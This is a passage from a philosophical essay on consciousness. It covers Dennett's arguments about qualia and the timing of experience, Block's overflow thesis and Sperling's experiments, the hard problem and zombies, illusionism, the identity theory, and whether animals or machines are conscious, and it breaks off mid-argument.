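Dennett thought that such tests work only for extreme cases. A taster's words and actions depend on both how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste. If the taste has changed slightly and his standards have changed slightly less than he thinks, his behaviour shows only the combined result. Chase can't separate the two by introspection either, because his opinion about the taste also depends on both.

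That might be only a practical limit, due to measurements that are too coarse. Dennett therefore added a case in which we know all the physiology. Surgeons rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, salt tastes sour, and so on. In time he adapts completely, and no behavioral test can distinguish him from the man he was before. Physiologists then discover that he adapted through a change in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. According to Dennett, this leaves two possibilities. Sugar may still taste salty to Chase, although he no longer notices because his memories have changed to match. Or the comparison with memory may take place before the experience of tasting, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again. The physiologists know exactly where the comparison happens, but not whether the experience comes before or after it, and they can't rely on Chase's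 opinion because that is what they were trying to check.

Dennett inferred that nobody has the special, direct knowledge of qualia that philosophers had claimed. He compared Chase's opinion that his sense of taste is unchanged to an opinion that he has no fever, which a thermometer could show to be wrong. His argument is convincing about changes over six years, but it doesn't follow that Chase could be equally wrong about whether the coffee in his mouth tastes bitter now.

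Dennett also suspected that the question about the tasters falsely presupposes that the taste is separate from the liking. When Chase tells his wife his story, she says that adding the dislike changes the experience. People often call beer an acquired taste, but an experienced drinker may deny that he has come to like the flavour of his first sip, because nobody could like *that*. If he is right, Chase and Sanborn may be describing the same change in different words. But the tests for the extreme cases are a reason not to treat the whole question this way. Damage to Sanborn's taste buds and an education in coffee would have different effects on how well each man could tell drinks apart.

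### The spot that turned green too early

Four years later Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne extended the argument to experiences lasting a fraction of a second. They started from the phi phenomenon, an illusion in which a spot of light flashes on a screen, another flashes close by a moment later, and people see a single spot move. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976. When a green spot followed a red one after 200 milliseconds, people saw a red spot start across the screen and abruptly turn green about halfway. They could show with a pointer where it had changed.

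People seem to see the spot change color before the second, green flash, when nothing is on the screen and they have no way to know that the spot will turn green. Unless they can see into the future, their brains must supply the movement after the green spot has arrived. Dennett and Kinsbourne described two ways this could happen.

On the "Orwellian" explanation, the person first experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one, with no movement between them. Almost at once, a false memory of a moving spot replaces her memory of both. The name comes from the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which rewrites old records. The "Stalinesque" explanation is named after Stalin's show trials, which really took place but presented invented evidence. On this explanation, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, and adds the movement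 before the person experiences either spot. She then accurately remembers experiencing the illusory movement.

Over longer periods, we ordinarily distinguish between misremembering an experience and having a mistaken one. Suppose someone tampers with your brain on Monday so that you seem to remember a woman in a hat at Sunday's party. You had no experience of her on Sunday, and your memory is false. Dennett and Kinsbourne then shortened the interval. A long-haired woman jogs past, and within about a second an old memory of a different woman, who wore glasses, mixes with what you saw. You sincerely report that the jogger wore glasses. Perhaps you saw her without them and then misremembered, or perhaps you seemed to see glasses from the start.

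Asking people to press a button as soon as they experience red may not settle the matter for the coloured spots. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected people to press equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. Such responses are nearly as fast as nerves and muscles allow, too fast to include a delay of 200 milliseconds. So the person seems to have experienced red before the green spot appeared, as the Orwellian explanation requires. But a defender of the Stalinesque explanation can say that the person detected the red spot unconsciously, pressed the button in response, and experienced the spot only afterwards.

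The same thing happens with metacontrast, an effect in which a disc flashes on a screen and then a ring appears that fits closely around the disc's position. People report only the ring. If they have to guess whether there were two shapes, however, they do better than chance. The two explanations can accommodate every one of these results:

| Result | Orwellian: overwritten afterwards | Stalinesque: edited beforehand |
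|---|---|---|
| People report a moving spot that changes colour | Their memory of the experience is false | They correctly report an illusory experience |
| They press the button before the green spot could affect them | They respond to an experience of red | They respond to red unconsciously |
| They deny seeing the disc but guess well | They saw the disc and forgot it | They registered the disc without seeing it |
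| They cannot tell from memory which explanation is right | The false memory is as vivid as a real one | The illusion is as vivid as a real movement |

Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that future data would fit both explanations too. The two sides agree about when and where in the brain each piece of information arrives, and when and where the mistake occurs. They disagree only about whether the mistake comes before or after the moment of consciousness. If there were one place in the brain where everything had to arrive before a person could experience it, the order of arrival would settle the question. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought the mind received its information through a small gland in the middle of the brain. Hardly anyone now believes in such a place. Different parts of the brain work out a spot's colour, position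 and movement at different times, and the results begin to affect action and memory without first passing through a single place. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that, without such a place, there is no fact about which explanation is right.

### Is Dennett a verificationist?

This looks like an argument from "nobody could tell" to "there is nothing to tell", and several commentators called it verificationism. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, replied that they were realists. Experiences are real events in the brain, and scientists can time them, though only as precisely as events of that kind allow. They compared a person to the British Empire, which signed a truce with the United States on 24 December 1814 and fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks later because the news had not arrived. Even if we knew to the minute when each official heard about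 the truce, the question of exactly when the Empire learned of it would have no answer, because the Empire was nothing more than its officials and institutions. Likewise, a person is nothing more than the processes that make her up, and these register the red spot at different times.

This reply treats the question about the coloured spots like the question of whether Romans still spoke Latin in the year 800, without relying on the verification principle. To show how the two questions could be alike, Dennett and Kinsbourne suggested that an event in the brain becomes conscious when it joins the activity that is temporarily dominant in the cerebral cortex. The suggestion sets no minimum for how long or how strongly the event must take part. If consciousness begins gradually, over a period about as long as the gap between the flashes, some events will be neither clearly conscious nor clearly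 unconscious.

But whether consciousness begins gradually is a question about the brain, and the answer could be no. One commentator pointed out that scientists might still discover a property that conscious events acquire suddenly. Dennett and Kinsbourne answered that we would need some reason to treat this property as the mark of consciousness, because we can't just look at brain events and see which ones "glow in the dark". The obvious reason would be that the property correlates with what people say they experience. But what they say fits both explanations, so here the argument does depend on what anyone could test.

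In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) accepted the label "first-person operationalism" for the rule that whatever a subject can't report is not part of the subject's consciousness. (Operationalists identify a property with the procedure for detecting it.) The rule is narrower than Schlick's principle because it concerns only consciousness. It also gives the subject unusual authority. She can be wrong about what caused her experience or how it has changed since last year, but there is no experience hidden from her that a scientist could discover.

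Dennett defended the rule by comparing consciousness to fame. It would be contradictory to say that a man was famous, but so briefly that his fame had no effect on anyone, because being famous consists in having effects on other people. Dennett thought that being conscious of something similarly consists in its effects on memory, speech and action, and therefore that an experience with no such effects is impossible.

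Dennett's comparison with fame makes his view clear but gives little reason to accept it. A man can't be famous for a tenth of a second, but it isn't obviously absurd that a pain could last that long. The rule also can't require a lasting memory, because some sedatives let patients talk and complain during an operation but not remember it afterwards. Those patients could report their discomfort at the time, so Dennett can accept that they felt it. But then the ability to report matters more than the report, and we have to ask how long an event must remain reportable, and how easily. These questions bring back the vagueness the rule was supposed to remove.

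Block's more basic objection, in passages that Dennett and Kinsbourne quote, was that they assumed without argument that experience consists in judgments about how things seem. He thought that phenomenal consciousness, if it exists, involves more than judgment, so some brain representations of the red spot might be phenomenally conscious while others are not. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked how Block proposed to find out which ones were conscious. They argued that asking the subjects would give him only their judgments, and that to find the answer in their brains he would already need to know which activity to look for.

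The American philosopher Robert Van Gulick accepted the consequence, holding that there could be a fact about how something was for a person even if it passed too quickly to produce a belief or a report. David Rosenthal, also American, suggested a way to investigate such facts. He pointed out that theories often let us distinguish things we could not otherwise tell apart, as when astronomers find cadmium in the sun. If a theory of consciousness had succeeded in the clear cases, we might similarly use it to work out what happened during the 200 milliseconds between the spots. Dennett agreed that theories can reveal such differences, but insisted that we need a reason to extend the theory to the disputed case.

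One can also agree with Dennett about the coloured spots and reject his rule. *Awareness, mental phenomena, and consciousness*, a paper that tries to combine his view with Rosenthal's, argues that the choice between the two explanations rests on a confusion between theories of mental phenomena and theories of awareness. It also argues that Dennett should give up first-person operationalism and allow that people can be mistaken about their inner states. This seems a better position than Dennett's. If consciousness has no sharp beginning, we can deny that there is a fact about the coloured spots and still allow that people have some experiences they fail to report.

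A change to the experiment supports this more limited conclusion. When the gap between the flashes is somewhat longer, people report a stationary red spot, then a green one, and then a sense that the first must have moved across and changed colour. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that this experience differs noticeably from seeing the spot move. So people can recognise the Orwellian order of events, with the experience first and the reinterpretation afterwards, when it happens slowly enough. As the gap shrinks, their reports stop distinguishing it from the alternative. The two explanations are meaningful throughout, but we may need a theory to determine which, if either, is right over the shortest intervals.

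### Letters that people saw but could not name

The coloured spots raise a question about timing. A more general question is whether people have experiences that they cannot access at all, in Block's sense of access. Both sides most often discuss evidence from the American psychologist George Sperling, who in 1960 flashed letters on a screen for a twentieth of a second. When he showed twelve letters in three rows of four, people could usually name only four or five. Many insisted that they had seen all twelve, but the letters faded while they were naming the first few.

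Sperling then asked people to name the letters in just one row. After the letters were gone, a high, medium or low tone indicated which row to name. People got about three of its four letters right. Since they could not know in advance which row it would be, they must have had about three letters from every row available when the tone sounded, or about nine of the twelve. When Sperling delayed the tone by a second, the advantage almost disappeared.

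Block took this result to support what people say about their experience. On his reading, they experience the particular shapes of all or nearly all the letters, but the system that makes information available for report has room for only about four. Experience therefore "overflows" access, he concludes. The tone only determines which part of the experience people can report before the rest is gone, and doesn't create the experience of a row.

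Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), argued instead that before the tone, people are conscious of the few letters they attend to and that there are others, but not of which letters the others are. On this view, information about those letters is stored unconsciously, and the tone brings one row to consciousness before the store fades. Choosing between these interpretations is like choosing between the two explanations of the coloured spots. Either people had already experienced a particular letter in the bottom row and would have lost it without the tone, or they experienced it as a particular letter only because of the tone.

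Cohen and Dennett have some evidence that people overestimate what they see. In one version of Sperling's experiment, researchers replaced some letters with meaningless shapes that looked like letters, and people still said they had seen only letters. In another study, a computer tracked readers' eyes and replaced every word except the one they were looking at with rows of Xs. The readers noticed nothing unusual. But when the rest of the text is removed from the screen entirely, people notice at once that it is missing. Cohen and Dennett concluded that people are aware that there are words around the one they are reading, but not of what those words are.

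These findings weaken Block's case, which relies on people's conviction that they saw every letter, but they don't refute it. Someone might experience the exact shape of a false letter and take it for a real one, as people do when they miss a printing error. A reader who doesn't notice that a word has turned into Xs may have experienced the word but not retained that experience long enough to compare it with the Xs. Experience would still overflow access if people experienced the blurred shapes of eight letters and could report only four, so Block doesn't need to claim that they see the edges of a page sharply.

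A 2013 study by Claire Sergent and colleagues gives some support to Cohen and Dennett. They showed people a single patch of stripes so faint that they often missed it. A cue that drew attention to the right place made people more likely to see the stripes, even when it came up to 400 milliseconds after the stripes had disappeared. There was only one patch to report, so a limit on how much people could report can't explain why they missed it. The late cue seems to have turned an unconscious trace into an experience, as Cohen and Dennett say the tone does in Sperling's experiment. But Sperling's letters were easy to see, unlike the stripes, and a defender of Block can say that the cue kept people from forgetting a weak experience they had already had.

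### The perfect experiment

Cohen and Dennett also argued that no result could ever favour theories like Block's. In their thought experiment, surgeons isolate the areas of a woman's brain that process colour. These areas still work exactly as before, but can no longer send signals to the parts involved in attention, memory, language and decisions. The rest of her visual system is intact. When the surgeons show her a red apple, she recognises it but says she sees no colour. If red used to make her tense, it no longer does, because that reaction would require a connection between the colour areas and the rest of her brain.

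Several theories of consciousness seem to imply that she still experiences red. According to the Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for example, visual information first sweeps forward through the brain without producing experience. Experience arises when activity passes back and forth between visual areas for long enough, and access requires this activity to spread to the front of the brain. The activity that Lamme associates with experience still occurs in the woman's colour areas. Cohen and Dennett replied that she sincerely denies seeing red, and nothing else about her suggests that she does. If this experiment can't refute the theory, they argued, no experiment can, and the theory lies outside science.

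Cohen and Dennett considered whether the colour area might have its own experience, cut off from the patient's. Connecting it to a loudspeaker would not help, because it has no means of deciding what to say. If surgeons gave it the means to choose and describe its thoughts, it would probably report red, but only because they had supplied access. On Cohen and Dennett's view, another patient who is completely paralysed can be conscious without behaving at all, as long as she can attend to what she hears and remember it.

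In a 2012 reply, *A true science of consciousness explains phenomenology*, Lamme and Johannes Fahrenfort held that a science of consciousness has to explain experience and can't replace it with functions. This answers the charge that they had changed the subject, but they still need a method for identifying experiences that nobody reports.

In 2007, four years before the perfect experiment, Block suggested in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* starting with clear cases, where people are completely confident about their experience and we have no reason to doubt them. Scientists would find out what kind of brain activity underlies experience in those cases, then look for the same kind in systems whose workings people can't report. If they found it in the woman's colour areas, they would have a reason to think there was an experience of red.

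The weakness of this method is that its cases are clear only because people report their experiences, and so have access to them. Suppose that whenever people say they see red, activity passes back and forth between their visual areas and also spreads to the front of the brain. The activity in the visual areas may be enough for experience, with the spread needed only for the report, or experience may require both. Studying more cases of the same kind won't show which is true.

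But Cohen and Dennett face the same difficulty. They say the woman doesn't experience red, and the perfect experiment can't confirm this, because Lamme's theory also predicts that she will deny experiencing it. Her denial shows that she lacks access, which nobody disputes. A theory can also be scientific even if one of its consequences can't be tested. Ordinary physics implies that Yudkowsky's spaceship still exists, and we believe this because physics has passed other tests. Lamme's theory would similarly need to do better than its rivals on cases that researchers can check.

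Another objection is that an experience of red would have to be someone's experience. Block had written that phenomenal consciousness has a certain "me-ness", and Dennett thought that this reintroduces access. He described how a snake uses sight or heat to strike a mouse, smell to follow it, and touch to find its head. Even if the mouse dies in plain view, the snake follows the scent trail. Each system has information that the others don't use, and Dennett asked what, if anything, the whole snake has access to. It is just as hard to say who experiences the red in the woman's isolated colour areas. In Sperling's experiment, at least, the experience of the letters would belong to the person who can name whichever row the tone selects.

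### Noises that people notice when they stop

If a refrigerator switches off while you are reading, you may notice the silence and seem to realise that you had been hearing the hum all along. Block used a similar example, a drill in the street, to suggest that people can experience a sound before they have access to it. In *Experiencing without knowing?* (2023), Amir and colleagues tested this by playing a background noise that participants did not notice until it stopped, then asking them what it had been like. The 40 participants in the first experiment could judge the quality of a sound that they had not known they were hearing. From a second experiment, with 40 more people, Amir and colleagues concluded that neither unconscious processing nor a reaction to the moment when the noise stopped fully explained the result.

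This is better evidence for Block's view than Sperling's letters, because the participants did not already believe that they were hearing something. It is still indirect, since they judged the noise only once they had access to a memory of it. Cohen and Dennett could reply that the brain stored the sound unconsciously and that its ending produced the first experience of it, or that the participants had some access all along, because people attend slightly to their surroundings even while concentrating on something else. The second experiment makes the first reply less plausible. To assess the other, we would need to know how little access counts as having none.

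Research on "inattentional blindness" raises a similar problem about reports. People concentrate on a task while an unexpected object appears on a screen, and many say afterwards that they noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists have often concluded that these people did not see the object. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues questioned this in experiments published in 2025. They asked people who denied noticing anything to say where the object had been, or what colour or shape it was, and as a group these people did better than chance. The researchers also included trials with no unexpected object, to measure how readily people said they had noticed something, and found that people tended to say no unless they were fairly sure.

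Good guesses alone would not show that people had seen the object, since blindsight patients also guess well. But if people say no whenever they are unsure, some of those who denied noticing anything may have had a faint experience of the object. This is a problem for anyone who uses a single yes-or-no answer to decide what a person was conscious of. It is less of a problem for Dennett's rule, which concerns what people can report, because some of those who said no might have described the object if the researchers had asked differently.

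Experimenters can now test claims about experiences that people fail to report at first but gain access to later. They can measure how much detail the brain stores without consciousness, and for how long, then check whether people's later judgments contain more detail than that store could supply. If the judgments did, the best explanation would be that people had the experience before they had access to it. No comparable test exists for the woman with the isolated colour areas, because she never gains access to the red. We would have to rely on a theory that we had come to trust in other cases to decide whether she experiences it.

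## Does the question why experience exists rest on a mistake?

Suppose neuroscientists could use such a theory to work out exactly which brain activity comes with an experience of red. Someone could still ask why that activity comes with any experience at all, since it seems a brain could sort apples from limes without anybody feeling anything.

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) named this the hard problem in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining what minds do, such as telling things apart, focusing attention and reporting their own mental states. He expected the easy problems to take a century or two of difficult work, but we know what a solution would look like, because we explain an ability by finding a mechanism that produces it.

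Biologists explained genes in this way, by showing how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information. Someone who accepted this explanation but still asked how DNA could be a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers thought that a similar question about experience involves no misunderstanding. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that brain rhythms of 35 to 75 cycles a second underlie consciousness, partly because such rhythms might bind information about an object's colour and shape. If they were right, we would know how the brain binds information, but not why binding should feel like anything.

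Vitalists once made similar claims about life. They doubted that chemistry could explain how living things grow and reproduce, so they proposed a vital spirit, which biologists dropped once they understood the chemistry. Chalmers replied that vitalists introduced the spirit to explain what organisms do, whereas experience is itself one of the things we want to explain. But this reply assumes that explaining everything a mind does would leave experience unexplained. Schier and Carruthers (2017) argue in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue, that nobody has defended that assumption without taking it for granted.

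### Zombies

The best-known defence uses zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. The argument goes as follows:

1. We can conceive of a zombie without contradiction.
2. If so, a complete physical description of a person does not entail that she has experiences, and cannot by itself explain why she has them.
3. Whatever we can conceive of without contradiction is possible in the widest sense, even if the laws of nature rule it out.
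4. There could therefore have been a world physically identical to ours but without experience.
5. Experience is therefore something over and above the physical.

The first two steps lead to the hard problem, and the other three to dualism. Chalmers accepted both conclusions. He proposed that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge, and that extra laws of nature connect it with physical processes. Those laws would prevent zombies from existing in our world.

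A zombie is the extreme case of a difference that no test could reveal. Locke's two men might have had different brains, and a scan would show that the woman's colour areas were isolated. But a zombie has the same brain as its conscious twin, down to the last atom, and it also insists that it is conscious. On a strict verification principle, the claim that someone is a zombie is therefore meaningless. On Weintraub's looser version, the claim is meaningful but very improbable, because simplicity counts against it. The zombie argument requires only that zombies are conceivable, so their improbability doesn't affect it.

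The 2020 PhilPapers survey gave philosophers options that roughly match these steps. About 16 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are inconceivable, which contradicts the first step. About 37 per cent thought them conceivable but impossible, which contradicts the third, and 24 per cent thought them possible. Opinion had hardly changed since the 2009 survey, when the first two options drew 16 and 36 per cent (Chalmers 2018, *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*).

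In the same survey, about 62 per cent of respondents said that there is a hard problem and 30 per cent said that there is not. About 52 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 32 per cent rejected it, so many philosophers probably think both that the problem is real and that experience is physical. Asked which theory of consciousness they favoured, 33 per cent chose functionalism, 22 per cent dualism, 13 per cent the identity theory and 8 per cent panpsychism, the view that even basic matter has some form of experience. Only about 5 per cent chose eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism.

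### Is experience an illusion?

Illusionists think the hard problem has a false presupposition. The British philosopher Keith Frankish illustrates the idea with psychokinesis in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). Suppose a performer seems to bend a spoon by thought alone. We could revise physics to allow for psychic forces, or look for a known force, such as magnetism, that his mind might control. Or we could look for the trick. If he bent the spoon before the show, the question "How did his mind bend it?" has no correct direct answer, but we can still explain why his mind seemed to bend it.

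Frankish takes the third approach to phenomenal consciousness. He agrees that people see colours and have pains, if this means that they are in states with certain causes and effects. He also agrees that people can introspect these states. But he thinks introspection distorts them, making a complicated brain state appear as a simple feeling. Dennett compared this to the icons on a computer screen. You can delete a file by dragging it to a picture of a bin, although there is no bin in the machine.

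This is "strong" illusionism. "Weak" illusionists say that feelings exist but are not private, indescribable or nonphysical, even if they seem to be. Frankish and Chalmers agree that the weak version does not remove the hard problem. Someone who has never thought of pain as private or nonphysical can still ask why it hurts.

Frankish has two main reasons for taking the strong version seriously. First, if something resists physical explanation and we can detect it from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is often that we are mistaken about it. Second, we cannot check introspection by introspecting again, and when we check it from outside, by examining the brain, we find nothing like the simple feelings that people describe.

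A common objection is that we cannot be mistaken about experience in this way. A spoon can seem to bend by thought when it does not, but if I seem to be in agony, that seeming is itself an experience, which is what we wanted to explain. The American philosopher John Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Frankish replies that "seeming" can mean judging instead of feeling. For example, the readers who missed the rows of Xs may have judged that they saw the whole page in detail, and this false judgment need not involve an extra experience of detail.

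Chalmers accepts that this makes illusionism consistent, but he still thinks it is false. His argument is that people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism is true, nobody does. An illusionist can answer that the theory predicts Chalmers will find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers agrees about the prediction, but says his evidence is the fact that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious.

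Frankish asks how anyone could have such evidence. When a woman thinks or talks about her pain, her brain has to represent it, and that process could go wrong. If she also had direct acquaintance with the pain that could never mislead her, that acquaintance could not cause her to say "ouch" or to remember the pain tomorrow. This is a problem for anyone who claims infallible knowledge of experience, but evidence doesn't have to be infallible. A woman with a toothache has better reason to believe that it hurts than to believe that whatever resists physical explanation is probably an illusion. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, Frankish grants that the belief in phenomenal consciousness is powerful, but recommends that we distrust it and see how far illusionist research can go. That is a sensible reason to do the research, but we don't have to accept its conclusion in advance.

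Some of this dispute may be about words. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, examines several definitions and concludes that illusionists deny phenomenal consciousness in a sense that is open to reasonable doubt, while their critics defend it in a sense that isn't. Frankish allows that an experience is "like something" for a person who is aware of it through introspection. But the two sides still disagree about whether a complete account of what a headache does, including what it leads people to think about it, would leave out the fact that it hurts.

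### Is experience the same thing as a brain process?

The British philosopher David Papineau agrees that headaches hurt, but he thinks the mistake is to treat the hurting and the brain process as two things. In his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he objects to asking why brain processes "give rise to" experience. Fire gives rise to smoke because they are different things, but H2O does not give rise to water, nor do the books on his shelves give rise to his library. If pain is a certain process in the brain, nobody has to explain why the two go together, just as nobody has to explain why George Orwell was always in the same room as Eric Blair, since Orwell was Blair's pen name.

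Such an identity would explain how pain can affect behavior, which is a good reason to accept it. Pain seems to make people wince, and so does activity in their brains. If pain is something separate from that activity, either it does nothing or each wince has two separate causes. Identifying pain with the brain activity avoids both results, because the wince then has a single cause.

But pain and brain activity seem different in a way that Orwell and Blair don't. Many physicalists explain this by saying that we have two kinds of concept for one thing. A girl can learn to recognise pain by having it, without knowing that she has a brain. A neuroscientist can describe the same process in terms of cells and chemicals, even if she has never felt that kind of pain. We can't get from one concept to the other by reasoning, so we can always imagine the pain without the brain activity, and vice versa.

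Chalmers summarises a dilemma for this explanation on his web page *papers on consciousness*. Either the special features of these concepts fail to explain the gap, or we cannot explain the features themselves in physical terms. For example, some philosophers compare the concept of pain to the ability to recognise a certain kind of cactus. But people who can recognise a cactus without knowing any botany don't wonder how a mere plant could be *that*, so something else must make pain puzzling.

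Papineau also doubts that the gap between concepts explains the puzzlement. Philosophers can't agree whether experience is the only thing we can't deduce from physics, so ordinary people are unlikely to be reacting to that. He thinks they start with a strong intuition that the mind is distinct from the brain, and then naturally wonder how the brain could produce it. Psychologists would have to find out where the intuition comes from.

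Critics of the identity answer say that water is a misleading example, because we can explain why water is H2O. We use "water" to mean roughly the clear liquid in lakes and rivers that freezes at zero degrees and dissolves salt. Chemists can explain why H2O behaves this way, and it follows from their explanation that H2O is water. We don't use "pain" to mean "whatever makes people wince", so no such explanation is available for pain. Chalmers concludes that even if pain is a brain process, we would have to accept the link as basic, much as we accept a fundamental law.

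Papineau can reply that a thing's identity with itself needs no explanation, even when we cannot deduce it. That seems right, but we need evidence that there is only one thing. Letters and birth records can rule out a second man besides Blair, but every brain scan that fits the identity theory also fits Chalmers's view that a strict law connects two things. We have to choose on other grounds, and the identity theory does well there because it is simpler and lets pain cause wincing. It gives us a good reason to stop asking why pain and the brain process go together, but it doesn't explain why this process is a feeling when most processes in the body are not.

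Alex Gomez-Marin and Juan Arnau object to the same phrase for the opposite reason. In *The False Problem of Consciousness*, they argue that neuroscientists assume the brain produces experience, although brain damage shows only that the two are closely connected. They quote the French philosopher Henri Bergson's point that a coat falls if you pull out the nail it hangs on, but this doesn't make the coat and the nail alike. Their warning about the evidence is fair, but we can drop the word "produces" and still ask why experience is connected with some brain activity and not the rest.

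### Dissolving the question

Yudkowsky's method begins with the person asking the question, whereas both answers so far begin with a claim about what exists. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* describes a familiar argument about whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says it does, like any other falling tree. Another asks how there can be a sound that no one hears.

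Both people think that the falling tree makes the air vibrate and that no one has an experience of hearing it. Both would expect a tape recorder left under the tree to pick up a crash. But one uses "sound" to mean the vibrations, and the other uses it to mean the experience. Once we separate these meanings, there are two questions, and both people accept the same answer to each.

Yet one of them may still want to ask whether it was *really* a sound, and Yudkowsky wants to explain that feeling too. Suppose the brain categorizes things with a network in which a central unit for the category is linked to outer units, one for each feature. Vibrations and hearing ordinarily occur together, and the central unit for "sound" switches on. In the forest the unit for vibrations is on and the unit for hearing is off, so the central unit gets mixed signals. The person already knows the state of every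 outer unit, but because the central one is unsettled, he feels there is still a fact to discover. Once he understands why he has this feeling, he should lose interest in the question. Yudkowsky writes in *Dissolving the Question* that "Really dissolving the question doesn't leave anything behind," so he treats any remaining dissatisfaction as a sign of failure.

*Righting a Wrong Question* suggests replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?", which must have an answer whether or not free will exists. The same change turns the question about experience into "Why do I think I am conscious?" Cognitive scientists can investigate that, and we can then see whether anyone still wants to ask why experience exists.

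The falling tree shows why this may not be enough. We settled that argument by separating vibrations from the experience of hearing, and we needed both. When someone asks why hearing comes with experience, we can't separate the meanings and drop the remainder, because the remainder is the experience. We could treat "experience" like the central unit, as a label that adds nothing once we know all the functions, only if we assumed that experience consists of functions. Dissolving the question would then depend on illusionism or some form of functionalism.

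Explaining why people ask a question does not show that the question is mistaken. A neuroscientist could in principle explain how an astronomer's brain led her to wonder why the night sky is dark, but the astronomer's question would still need an answer. The feeling that a question remains unanswered is not a reliable test either. People who have measured two lines in a drawing and found them equal may still see one as longer. If introspection misleads us as persistently, as Frankish believes, the hard problem could go on feeling hard long after someone had shown that it was a mistake.

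### The meta-problem

In 2018 Chalmers suggested a project that people on every side could share, which is to explain why we think there is a hard problem. He called this the "meta-problem". It is an easy problem in his sense because it concerns what people say and judge. He asked for an explanation that does not mention consciousness, which rules out the answer that we find experience puzzling because it is puzzling.

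A successful explanation would have to account for why people say that brain processes don't seem to explain experience, that a colour-blind scientist could not know what red looks like, that your green could be my red, and that there could be zombies. It should also cover why some people don't find these claims tempting and, ideally, how the tendency to make them evolved.

It must also explain why experience puzzles us more than other mental states. Any intelligent system needs to keep track of its own states, and some theorists think this alone would make it find consciousness mysterious. But we also keep track of our beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and we don't find them mysterious in the same way. Chalmers thinks the most promising idea is that the brain represents itself as directly aware of simple qualities, such as redness, without representing the machinery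 involved. He admits that this is closer to a description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

Researchers could test such ideas by studying people's judgments or by building programs. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris made a program that reasons about its own states and produces reports a little like ours, but it is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proposes that a particular way of processing sensory signals would leave a creature puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world. He hopes this will dissolve the hard problem as well.

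All three deflationary answers need a solution to the meta-problem. Illusionists need it to explain the illusion, Papineau needs it to explain why a true identity seems false, and Yudkowsky's method is to find one. Nobody has yet found a solution that meets these conditions, and finding one would not show which answer is right. We can explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing events in her brain, without mentioning tables, but her belief is still reasonable if a table caused those events. Similarly, a successful explanation of belief in experience would count against that belief only if experience was neither among the causes it described nor identical with any of them. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, goes further and argues that work on the meta-problem probably won't make the hard problem any easier.

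### Why do zombies complain of toothache?

The same point about causes leads to the most serious objection to zombies. Your zombie twin says "My tooth hurts" whenever you do. If you write a book arguing that no physical theory can explain pain, your twin writes the same book. Physical causes must fully explain your twin's book, since your twin has no experiences to write about. Your book has the same physical causes, so if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, they fully explain your book too, and your pain had nothing to do with it. Frankish compares this to a belief in UFOs that we can trace entirely to causes unrelated to UFOs, which could be true only by coincidence.

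The objection does not depend on whether anyone could detect a zombie, though it may sound like verificationism because its target is a hypothesis about something that makes no observable difference. If a god could see directly which creatures have experiences, the zombie hypothesis would have a test, but it would be just as strange that your pain played no part in your complaints about it. The objection also assumes that the story is meaningful, since it relies on what would follow if the story were true.

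We can't test our belief that Yudkowsky's spaceship still exists, but the belief is no coincidence, because we watched the ship leave and know the laws that keep it going. If zombies are possible in the way the objection supposes, our belief in experience has never had any such connection with experience.

Chalmers has replied that we know our experiences by direct acquaintance, so what causes our beliefs does not matter. He also suggests that laws connecting experience with the brain might make our beliefs reliable, though he concedes that this would still seem something of a lucky coincidence, because the laws could have been different. The reply he now finds most promising is that experience plays the causal role that physics describes only from outside. Neurons carry out the computations in your brain, although a description of the computations need not mention neurons. Perhaps experience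 carries out physical processes in a similar way. Your pain would then help cause your complaint, while something else would have to play that role in your zombie twin.

But nobody has worked out how experience could play exactly the part that physics requires. The identity theory avoids this problem, because if pain is a brain process, it causes complaints the way brain processes do. Illusionists avoid it by denying that there is anything beyond brain processes to cause them. So the objection is a good reason to reject any view on which experience has no effects, but not a reason to call the hard problem meaningless.

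## Must there be a yes or no to whether an animal or a machine is conscious?

If pain is a process in the brain, as the identity theory holds, we still have to ask which process it is. The answer matters a great deal to whether pain can occur in an octopus, whose nervous system has a very different plan from ours, or in a computer, which has no nerve cells. Some philosophers think that no account of pain in the human brain, however good, could tell us whether the octopus feels it too, because the question has no answer.

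Many ordinary questions, such as whether Romans in 800 still spoke Latin, have no answer because a word in them has no precise enough meaning. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time goes from not bald to bald, and somewhere in between he is a borderline case. Philosophers call a word with borderline cases vague.

"Bald" is vague because people can have more or less hair. A word can also leave open what kind of thing it stands for. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau uses Block's example of an Arctic people who have a word for the whale oil they use every day. They then start using a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. Their word applies to the new product if it stands for anything with that look and use, but not if it stands for a substance that comes from whales. Their past use of the word doesn't settle which it stands for, because they had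 never needed to choose.

### What does "pain" stand for?

Papineau thinks that "pain" is like the word for whale oil. His argument goes roughly as follows:
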